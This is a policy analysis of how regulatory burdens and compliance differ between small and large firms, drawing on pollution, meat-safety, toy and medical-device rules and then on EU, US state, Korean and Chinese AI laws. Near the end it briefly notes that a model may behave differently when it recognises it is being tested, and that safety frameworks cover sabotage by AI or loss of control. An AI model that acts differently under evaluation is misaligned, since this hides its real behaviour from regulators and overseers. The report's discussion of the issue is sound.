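As with payrolls, low spending doesn't show that the rules were easy for small plants to follow. A plant that reported no spending may have been exempt, pollution-free or breaking the law, and the survey data don't distinguish between these cases. Trebbi and colleagues attributed small firms' lighter burden mainly to exemptions, but they studied regulation of every kind.

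A series of papers for the US Small Business Administration reached the opposite conclusion. The 2010 paper, by Crain and Crain, estimated that environmental compliance cost small businesses almost five times as much per employee as large ones. Becker and colleagues did not find this pattern. They also cite Harrington's criticism that an earlier paper in the series relied on a result for size measured by employees and ignored the result for size measured by sales, which showed the opposite.

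### Fewer and larger plants

Small plants seem to have lost ground under environmental law in the 1970s, even if they spent less. In *The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares*, Pashigian (1984) studied American manufacturing between 1972 and 1977, just after Congress passed the main clean-air and clean-water laws, and found that compliance reduced the number of plants and raised their average size.

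A shorter account, Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, compares the 20 industries with the highest pollution-control costs, such as copper smelting and oil refining, with a sample of 220 industries. In the five years after 1972, the number of plants in the high-cost industries fell by 5.9%, and output per plant (not adjusted for inflation) rose by 106%, compared with 55% in the wider sample. Small plants had been gaining market share in these industries before 1972, but their share then fell from 30% to 25%. Pashigian estimated that it would have been about 32% without environmental regulation.

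He allowed for rising energy prices, market growth and new workplace-safety rules. But he compared whole industries, and other changes in heavy industry could have favoured big plants in the same years. David Evans criticised the study partly for this. Evans used figures broken down by plant size and found that pollution control cost more per employee at larger plants in 375 of 403 industries, though the difference was statistically significant in only 214.

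Both findings can be true, because a cost survey only covers plants that are still open. If the small plants with the highest costs closed or were never built, costs at the remaining small plants would look low. Pashigian noted that federal standards were stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which protected established firms from newcomers. Becker and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for entrants, since a new small plant may have to buy expensive equipment without any exemption.

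### Which paper mills complied

Compliance records show whether a plant obeyed the law, which spending and market share do not. Gray and Shadbegian (2004), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, used the Environmental Protection Agency's records on 116 pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. They counted a mill as compliant in a given year only if it met the air-pollution rules in every quarter. Mills met this standard about three-quarters of the time.

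Larger paper mills were less likely to comply, and doubling a mill's output lowered its chance of complying by about six percentage points. Older mills and mills that made their own pulp also complied less often. Making pulp is a dirtier process than making paper from bought pulp. The size of the company that owned the mill had no significant effect.

A large mill may spread the cost of compliance over more paper, but it also has more places where something can go wrong. Regulators also directed more enforcement at large mills, which gave them more chances to find violations and may explain part of the gap. The sample covers only mills with continuous data for all 12 years, so it doesn't show how small newcomers behaved.

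The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because inspectors go where they expect violations. In the raw data, the mills that received the most enforcement complied least. To correct for this, Gray and Shadbegian predicted each mill's enforcement from its state, the year and how the state's members of Congress voted on environmental bills. Using these predictions, they estimated that one more inspection raised the chance of compliance by roughly 10%. The estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they included other enforcement actions, such as penalties and notices of violation, which did have a significant effect.

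Mills owned by larger firms responded less than other mills to inspections and more to the other actions. The researchers suggest that large plants may be used to regular inspections, and that firms selling to a national market worry more about bad publicity.

Gray and Shadbegian were also puzzled that most mills complied at all, given how few inspectors there were and how limited the fines were. One answer comes from Harrington's 1988 model, in which a regulator sorts firms into a trusted group that it rarely inspects and a distrusted group that it inspects often. A firm caught breaking a rule then faces years of closer attention as well as a fine, so it may comply even if the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile. The threat only works on a firm that expects to deal with the same regulator for years.

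### The meat and poultry rule of 1996

In July 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a food-safety rule for all federally inspected meat and poultry plants. It requires each plant to write its own plan using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The plant identifies where contamination could enter its process, chooses the points where it can control the danger, monitors those points and keeps records. Slaughterhouses and makers of raw ground meat must also stay within limits for Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, and government inspectors take samples to check.

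Every plant had to adopt written sanitation procedures in January 1997, and slaughterhouses had to start testing for *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. The department gave smaller plants more time to introduce hazard plans and meet *Salmonella* limits. Plants with 500 or more employees had to comply from January 1998, and those with 10 to 499 from January 1999. Very small plants, with fewer than 10 employees or annual sales under $2.5 million, had until January 2000.

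The USDA Economic Research Service's *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* reports plants' own figures for their spending and ranks the plants in each industry by size. The table gives average spending for the smallest and largest fifths, in cents per pound of meat. One-off costs are mostly for buildings and equipment.

| Type of plant | Yearly costs, smallest | Yearly costs, largest | One-off costs, smallest | One-off costs, largest |
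|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat processing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Under the meat rule, the smallest plants paid roughly three to six times as much per pound each year as the largest. The pollution surveys showed the opposite pattern. The most likely reason for the difference is that the meat rule gave small plants more time to comply but did not exempt them. Some of the averages are based on few plants. For example, only 14 of the smallest poultry slaughterhouses and nine of the largest answered all the cost questions.

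Plants spent little of the money on writing plans. Planning cost the average plant $6,800 to $8,700, depending on the industry, while property and equipment cost $252,000 to $631,000. Planning therefore made up 1% to 3% of long-term spending, though its share was presumably higher in a shop with five workers. The regulator had underestimated the total cost, partly because its forecast left out the extra workers plants would have to hire and some of the equipment they would need, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

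Across the industry, the rule added less than 1% to the cost of meat and poultry. But the largest plants, which produce most of the meat, also set its price, and their costs hardly rose. Very small plants that sold unusual products could charge their customers more. The USDA Economic Research Service expected mid-sized plants to face the most pressure because they sold the same products as the largest plants but had higher costs.

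Making a variety of products also raised compliance costs. Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, surveyed small and very small processors and examined products that plants had discontinued. They found that very small processors had higher compliance costs even after allowing for scale. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (2009) uses a national survey and concludes that the rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. It also finds that, except in chicken slaughter, the processing tasks the government prescribed cost 160% to 500% more than letting plants choose how to meet the standard.

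### Smaller plants changed less

*Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) drew on 27 interviews with plant managers, trade associations, food scientists and regulators. The interviews indicated that the smallest plants, despite their high cost per pound, thought the rule required fewer changes than large plants did. Large plants installed steam and hot-water systems to clean carcasses, rearranged their buildings and hired up to 20 more quality-control staff. The smallest typically gave one employee, often the owner, about an hour of extra duties a day. Many smaller plants also stopped making speciality and seasonal products rather than write a separate plan for each.

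We can't tell from the interviews whether an hour a day was enough for a plant that killed a few animals a week, or whether these plants complied formally by writing a plan but changed little on the floor.

Small plants had warned that the rule would put them out of business. Muth and colleagues compared the red-meat slaughterhouses open in 1993, 1996 and early 2000. Among very small plants, 12.5% left in the first period and 19.9% in the second. The first period lasted about three years and the second about four, so the yearly rate rose only from about 4.2% to 5%. The yearly rate fell from about 5.5% to 4.3% for plants with 10 to 500 employees, and just one of the 64 large plants left. New very small plants opened at a faster rate than before, probably because the economy was strong.

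The plants counted as having left include those that dropped below one animal a week, and may include some that switched from federal to state inspection, which restricted them to selling within their state.

Muth and colleagues found that smaller plants were much more likely to leave than large ones during the phase-in, even after allowing for age, location and other traits. That comparison can't show that the rule was responsible, since small plants fail more often in any period. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction … Regulation Cause Slaughter Plants to Exit?*, later compared the phase-in with the years before and after it. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to leave during the phase-in than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule may have sped up the closure of plants that would soon have closed anyway. It had little effect on small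 poultry plants during the phase-in, and any effect came later.

### Did the meat get cleaner?

The Salmonella limits directly test substantive compliance. For chicken, an inspector samples 51 carcasses, and the plant passes if no more than 12 test positive. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which enforces the rule, set the limit so that a plant with the old national average of 20% contamination would pass 80% of the time. By the same calculation, a plant with 30% contamination would still pass about one time in five.

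FSIS's *HACCP Implementation* gives results for large plants in their first year under the rule. Compared with studies from before the rule, the share of samples with salmonella fell from 20% to 10.9% for chickens, from 8.7% to 6.5% for pigs, from 7.5% to 4.8% for ground beef and from 49.9% to 36.4% for ground turkey. Of the 114 plants with a full set of samples, 100 passed, but about 91 would have passed if every plant had stayed at the old average. The agency thought it unlikely that the rule alone explained the improvement.

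The agency phased in both the rule and its Salmonella testing by plant size, so it has no matching series of tests from small plants for the years when only large ones were under the rule. Those tests could have shown whether contamination fell first at large plants, then at small ones, then at very small ones, as it should have if the rule worked.

The later figures are also hard to interpret because the mix of samples changed. CIDRAP's *USDA finding Salmonella less often in meat* reports that the share of positive samples across all products fell from 10.65% in 1998 to 3.8% in 2003. But in the first year of testing, every sample came from a large plant and more than half were chickens, which carry more Salmonella than pigs or beef. As the agency took more samples from other plants and products, the average would have fallen even if no plant had improved. The rate for chicken alone rose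 slightly, reaching 12.8% in 2003.

Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who worked for FSIS, estimated that the rule cut yearly illnesses from chicken by 190,000 by 2000 and had little effect after that, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. In their model, the share of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, then by only 13% up to 2007, according to the industry newsletter NCC Washington Report (2012). Food Safety News also covered the study in *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012).

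Williams and Ebel were more cautious in a later paper with colleagues, *Changes in Salmonella contamination in meat and poultry* (2020). They found that contamination had declined overall, though the decline varied between products and over time, and said that the data could not identify its causes. FSIS (2024) reported that contamination of poultry had halved since it introduced the limits, but that illness from poultry had held steady. Meeting a contamination limit is closer to the purpose of the rule than filing a plan, but people may still fall ill as often as before.

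### Harm at small and large sites

FSIS now sorts plants into three categories by their recent Salmonella tests, and a plant in category 3 has exceeded the limit. According to FSIS's *Young Chicken Carcasses Establishment Aggregate Categories* (2020), 6% of large chicken plants (8 of 139), 13% of small plants (5 of 38) and 55% of very small plants (12 of 22) were in category 3 in the year to February 2020.

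In FSIS (2018) figures for chicken parts, such as legs and wings, 32% of large plants, 34% of small ones and 50% of very small ones (6 of 12) were over the limit. This is the clearest sign in the meat records that the smallest producers do worse on actual safety, but it isn't a general rule. For turkey carcasses in 2019–20, all 23 large plants and all 13 small ones were in the best category.

The percentages also don't account for how much chicken each plant handles. A large plant may handle more birds in a day than a very small one does in a year, so the eight large plants over the limit could easily have sold more contaminated chicken than the 12 very small ones. A regulator who wants to prevent illness might start with those eight, though a shopper has more reason to worry about chicken from a very small plant.

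Deaths at work show a similar pattern. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), by John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found higher death rates at small workplaces than at large ones. Deaths are a better measure than injuries here because a death is much harder for an employer to leave unrecorded than a sprained back. A high death rate doesn't prove rule-breaking, though, since some work is dangerous even when everyone follows the rules. A small workplace may also belong to a large company, so death rates by workplace size don't directly show death rates by firm size.

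### Toys and medical devices

Unlike the meat rule, American law on children's products gives small makers permanent relief. After a wave of toy recalls over lead paint, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, which requires makers of children's products to have an accredited outside laboratory test their products. If a test costs $1,000, it adds $5 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 200 and half a cent in a batch of 200,000. Makers of handmade toys protested, and in 2011 Congress amended the law to give small makers relief.

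A maker can now skip outside laboratory testing for some requirements if it had no more than about $1 million in sales the year before (the figure rises with inflation), made no more than 7,500 units of the product, and registers each year with the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The product must still meet every safety limit, and the maker must certify that it does. Outside testing is still required for some of the gravest hazards, including lead paint, unsafe cribs and small parts that could choke a child.

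Congress thus lowered the cost of proving that a toy is safe without changing the safety standard. But the relief also removes a check on careless makers, who may not know that a plastic part contains too much of a restricted softener.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation makes far smaller allowances for small firms. A small manufacturer must produce clinical evidence like any other, and for all but the lowest-risk devices it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to check devices. Firms with fewer than 50 staff may use an outside expert in regulatory compliance, whereas larger firms must employ one. Every manufacturer must be able to cover its potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the firm's size. Adjusting the cover to the firm's size saves small firms some money, but it leaves the limited-assets problem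 in place, because a faulty implant from a small firm does as much damage to a patient as one from a large firm.

By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted more than 8,000 applications for certificates, but notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000. In 2023 the EU moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk. The extension applied to firms of every size that had applied for a new certificate in time, but it covered only devices already lawfully on the market under the previous rules. A start-up with a new device had to meet the new rules from the outset, much as new factories in Pashigian's study faced stricter standards than old ones.

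### Which findings carry over to AI developers?

None of these studies observed an AI developer, so any lesson for AI is an inference, and some findings apply better than others. The size of the cost gap between small and large meat plants should not be applied to AI developers. Most of a plant's long-term spending went on buildings and machinery, which a small plant can't buy in proportion to its output, whereas a small AI developer can rent computer chips by the hour.

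The costs of plans and tests are a closer match to the costs of AI safety rules. Meat industries whose spending on equipment differed by a factor of 2.5 had nearly the same planning costs, as one would expect of a fixed cost. A developer's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, resembles a hazard plan because the company writes it for its own process. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same however many people use it, just as a laboratory test costs the same for a batch of 200 toys as for a batch of 200,000. If the law requires separate tests for each model, a small developer with several specialised models may drop some of those models, as small meat plants dropped their seasonal sausages.

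Findings that depend on inspection apply less well to AI. Federal inspectors work inside American slaughterhouses whenever the plants are killing animals, so even a very small plant can't hide contamination for long. AI start-ups have no inspectors in their offices, so small developers may behave more like the small factories in the pollution surveys, half of which reported spending nothing. Laboratories with many products could also have a poor record like that of the larger mills, but the resemblance is loose because the mills' failures came from boilers and chimneys.

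Meat regulators can also take 51 samples from any chicken plant, large or small, and count the positives. AI regulators lack such a measure. Tests of AI models are less settled, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Officials who can't measure results tend to check documents, and the German privacy policies showed how firms respond to that.

Small factories also tend to do limited damage. A factory's pollution grows roughly with its output, so exempting the smallest ones leaves only a little of the pollution unregulated. But an AI company's headcount is a poor guide to the harm it could cause, because a five-person company can release a model that millions of people copy.

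## How do AI laws sort developers by size?

Lawmakers have rarely used headcount to decide who must comply with AI rules. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all look at how much computation a developer used to train a model, because more computation tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model could do more damage. The EU also regulates some products by what people use them for, regardless of who makes them. Staff numbers and revenue mostly affect how heavy the duties are and how large a fine can be.

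The table gives the main rules that lawmakers had adopted by December 2026.

| Law | What it measures | Threshold | Main duties | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Computation and range of abilities | About 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Most open models need no documentation |
| EU, systemic risk | Computation, or a Commission decision | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None in the articles for small firms |
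| EU, high-risk systems | What the system is for | No size threshold | Risk management, documentation, checks before sale | Simpler paperwork and lower fines for smaller firms; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Computation | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Transparency report, incident reports | No civil penalties below the revenue threshold |
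| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Computation and revenue | Also more than $500 million a year | Also a published safety framework and risk summaries | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Computation and revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Main duties fall only on large developers |
| South Korea, safety duties | Computation and impact | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Risk assessment and incident response | No fines for at least the first year |
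| China, public AI services | Possible influence on public opinion | No general size threshold | Security assessment and registration | Simpler registration for products built on a registered model |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act covers companies that put AI on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name. Deployers, which use a system in their work, have fewer duties.

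The Act sets no computation threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines suggest 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, so it covers many smaller developers.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases a model's weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two, unless the model poses a systemic risk. This exception depends on how a company releases its model, so Meta could use it as easily as a university spin-off could.

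The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small laboratory with an unusually efficient or popular model could therefore fall under the strictest rules.

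Those rules, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, require the provider to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. The article does not reduce these duties for small companies. Under one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages at the start of a European law, SMEs should have simpler ways to comply, but a recital does not give them a right to those.

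The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 delay

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it does. High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, or AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. A four-person start-up whose system ranks job applicants has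 these duties, while a 4,000-person company that makes a chatbot for drafting emails does not.

These duties were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The technical standards for companies to follow were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them.

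The delay helps companies of every size, but it may help established ones more. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. A start-up that launches a rival product in 2028 has to meet them all. The advantage may not last, because a significant change to the design ends the exemption and AI products change often.

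Other rules took effect sooner and apply to companies of any size. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended that use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

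### What smaller companies get

The original AI Act gave some help to SMEs, which have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. The 2026 law extended much of this help to small mid-caps. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, puts the limits for this class at fewer than 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The aim was to stop a growing company from losing all its help when it hired its 250th employee.

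Most of the help concerns high-risk systems. SMEs and small mid-caps can both describe their system on a simplified form, which the organisations that check systems before sale must accept. Under the law, a provider's quality management system, its internal procedures for keeping a product up to standard, should also be proportionate to the provider's size. Until 2026, only companies with fewer than ten staff could simplify parts of that system. Now any SME without partner or linked companies can, but small mid-caps can't.

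Both classes also get priority access to a planned EU sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Member states have until August 2027 to open their own sandboxes, a year later than first planned.

Like the American relief for small toymakers, these measures make compliance cheaper to demonstrate without lowering the safety standard. Their value will depend on the form and guidance that the Commission still has to write. There is no record yet of how small providers use the measures because the high-risk duties have not begun.

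Under the 2026 law, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. National authorities generally supervise a start-up that builds on someone else's model. Frontier labs will therefore deal mostly with one office, while start-ups deal with authorities in up to 27 countries. These may differ in budget and in how actively they enforce the rules, as Germany's data-protection authorities do.

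### How large can an EU fine be?

*Chapter XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets three maximum fines, depending on the violation: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems or transparency, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for an SME.

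An SME with turnover *T* that breaks a high-risk duty therefore faces a fine of at most

min(0.03 × *T*, €15 million).

A company with €2 million in turnover can be fined at most €60,000, because 3% of its turnover is far below €15 million. The limit is €140,000 for a prohibited practice and €20,000 for false information.

The original Act already contained this protection for SMEs, although CMS's guide presents it as a product of the 2026 law. The 2026 law extended it to small mid-caps, but only for the two lower levels, so a small mid-cap that engages in a prohibited practice still faces the higher figure.

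The relief doesn't apply to makers of general-purpose models, because it limits "each fine referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99, which covers high-risk systems, transparency and prohibited practices. Fines for breaking the duties on general-purpose models come from a separate provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, which caps them at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider of any size. The 2026 law left this cap unchanged.

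The maximum fines for four companies look like this, assuming that the first three also meet the other conditions for their size class.

| Turnover | Size class | High-risk or transparency violation | Prohibited practice | Violation by a maker of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | SME | €60,000 | €140,000 | €15 million |
| €50 million | SME | €1.5 million | €3.5 million | €15 million |
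| €150 million | Small mid-cap | €4.5 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| €1 billion | Large | €30 million | €70 million | €30 million |

A company with €2 million in turnover can be fined up to €15 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, which is 250 times the maximum it would face for breaking the rules on high-risk products. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to demand the full amount from such a company, though the company's lawyers can't promise that it won't.

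The size limits also create jumps in maximum fines. Before 2026, a company that outgrew the SME class at €50 million in turnover saw its maximum fine for a high-risk violation rise from €1.5 million to €15 million. The maximum now rises with turnover until the company outgrows the small mid-cap class, when it jumps from €4.5 million to €15 million.

The cap may be too low to deter the smallest companies. A maximum fine of €60,000 is less than a third of the price of the €200,000 safety assessment imagined in the first section. Because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, a start-up that had no sales that year would face a maximum fine of zero if the law is read literally. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which is a stronger threat because it could put a company with only one product out of business.

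The stricter rule for model makers avoids this problem. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, but investment doesn't count as turnover. With 100 staff and no sales, it would still count as an SME if no larger company controlled it. Three per cent of its turnover would be zero, so only the €15 million limit makes a fine possible.

### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other significant changes.

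A developer above that threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report such a risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

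A frontier developer counts as large, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which it used outside evaluators. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

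Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich group from avoiding the rules for large developers by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. If Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, trained a model above the threshold, California would count SpaceX's revenue as well as Cursor's.

The tiers also differ in enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no civil penalty under this law if they fail to. Few companies are likely to be in that position because training at this scale costs so much, but a well-funded laboratory with no product yet could be.

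The 150-person laboratory from the first section, with 10,000 rented chips, would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 29 days and the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in California's SB 53 after about 290 days. If it stopped training after three months, it would have all the EU's duties for systemic risk but none under SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now closer to California's law than it was when the legislature first wrote it. The original version defined large developers by how much they spent on computation. Under the agreement Governor Kathy Hochul reached when she signed the act in December 2025, its main duties apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The penalty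 is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of AI rules. The paper, from a Washington research institute, finds that laws and voluntary codes now largely agree that a frontier developer should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce its model's risks. They disagree more about which developers should do this. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state's.

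The state laws also differ on outside audits. California and New York lawmakers each considered requiring independent evaluation but removed the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which CSIS described in mid-2026 as recently approved. An audit is largely a fixed cost, but these state laws target developers that can afford one.

Colorado regulates important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, rather than powerful models. Its 2024 AI Act excused deployers with fewer than 50 staff from writing a risk-management policy and impact assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. The state postponed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision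 about them and to explain an unfavourable result. It would probably cover a start-up selling recruitment software but might never cover a frontier lab.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and meets further tests of how advanced it is and how much it could affect people. Other duties cover AI-generated content and systems with a high impact on people's lives or rights.

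The law also uses size to decide which foreign companies need a representative in South Korea. A company needs one if, in the previous year, it had worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) or AI service sales of 10 billion won, or if it averages a million daily users there. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would matter little to a frontier lab, though a start-up would notice it. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

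China has no general threshold for computation or revenue. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A small company with a public chatbot has, in principle, the same duty as Alibaba, but a company that builds on a registered model can often use a simpler local procedure, which gives product start-ups a reason to choose an approved supplier. Draft rules of December 2025 for chatbots that imitate human companions would have required a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

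### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants to replace the states' AI rules with a single, lighter federal law. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed withholding some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House made recommendations for legislation.

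An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the thresholds in California and New York stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Congress had not overridden them by June 2026, according to CSIS. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), dated 2 June, was still a discussion draft and not a formal bill. A company planning for 2027 therefore has to prepare for state duties that a later federal law might remove. A large developer can pay lawyers to follow both possibilities, and most smaller ones are below the state thresholds.

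### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a set of safety commitments with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the audits are both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

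For now they have none, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord has no threshold for computation or revenue and applies only to the six companies that signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign, and neither did any smaller model maker. But the signatories have agreed to something that California and New York declined to require by law. If Washington makes the commitments binding, it will have to decide which other companies they cover.

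### Four imaginary developers

Suppose a frontier lab in San Francisco has $20 billion in revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Every rule in the table for powerful models would apply to it, including New York's from January 2027. The EU could fine the lab up to $600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. California could seek $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour of the lab's revenue.

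A smaller model maker in Berlin, with 20 staff and €2 million in turnover, trains a language model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and releases the weights under an open licence. EU law requires it to have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but no technical documentation. California, New York and South Korea require nothing of it under their rules for powerful models. Its maximum EU fine is €15 million, more than seven times its turnover.

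A fine-tuner in Lyon with eight staff adapts that Berlin model to answer questions about building regulations, using 1% of the computation that the original training took. It has no duties as a model provider, because the Commission's guidelines normally treat a fine-tuner as a provider only if it used more than a third of the original computation. If it offers the adapted model as a chatbot, it must still make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

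A product start-up in Dublin also has €2 million in turnover, with 15 staff, and sells software that ranks job applicants using the San Francisco lab's model. It doesn't train models, so the rules on computation don't apply to it, but recruitment is a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027 it will have to manage risks, document the system and show that it meets the EU's requirements. It can use simplified forms, and the maximum fine for breaking these duties is €60,000. If it launches before that date and leaves the design largely unchanged, it can keep selling the product without meeting these duties.

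## Do the largest AI labs comply better than smaller model makers?

A frontier lab in San Francisco and a small model maker in Berlin have such different legal duties that counting their violations would mostly compare two sets of laws. It is fairer to start with things either company could do: publish a safety framework, sign the EU's code of practice, and disclose how it builds and tests its models. Frontier labs don't clearly do better on these measures. They tend to disclose more about risk than smaller model makers do, but less about how they build their models.

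Evidence about what companies do, as opposed to what they publish, comes almost entirely from frontier labs, because few outsiders have examined anyone else.

### Who has published a safety framework?

California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from large frontier developers. Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage by AI or loss of control over it. It also describes how the company protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. Much of it comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and remains a separate, voluntary policy.

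A developer with two such documents has a reason to promise less in the one that the state can enforce. Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI safety advocacy group, accused Anthropic of doing this in its compliance framework, which he said contained nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

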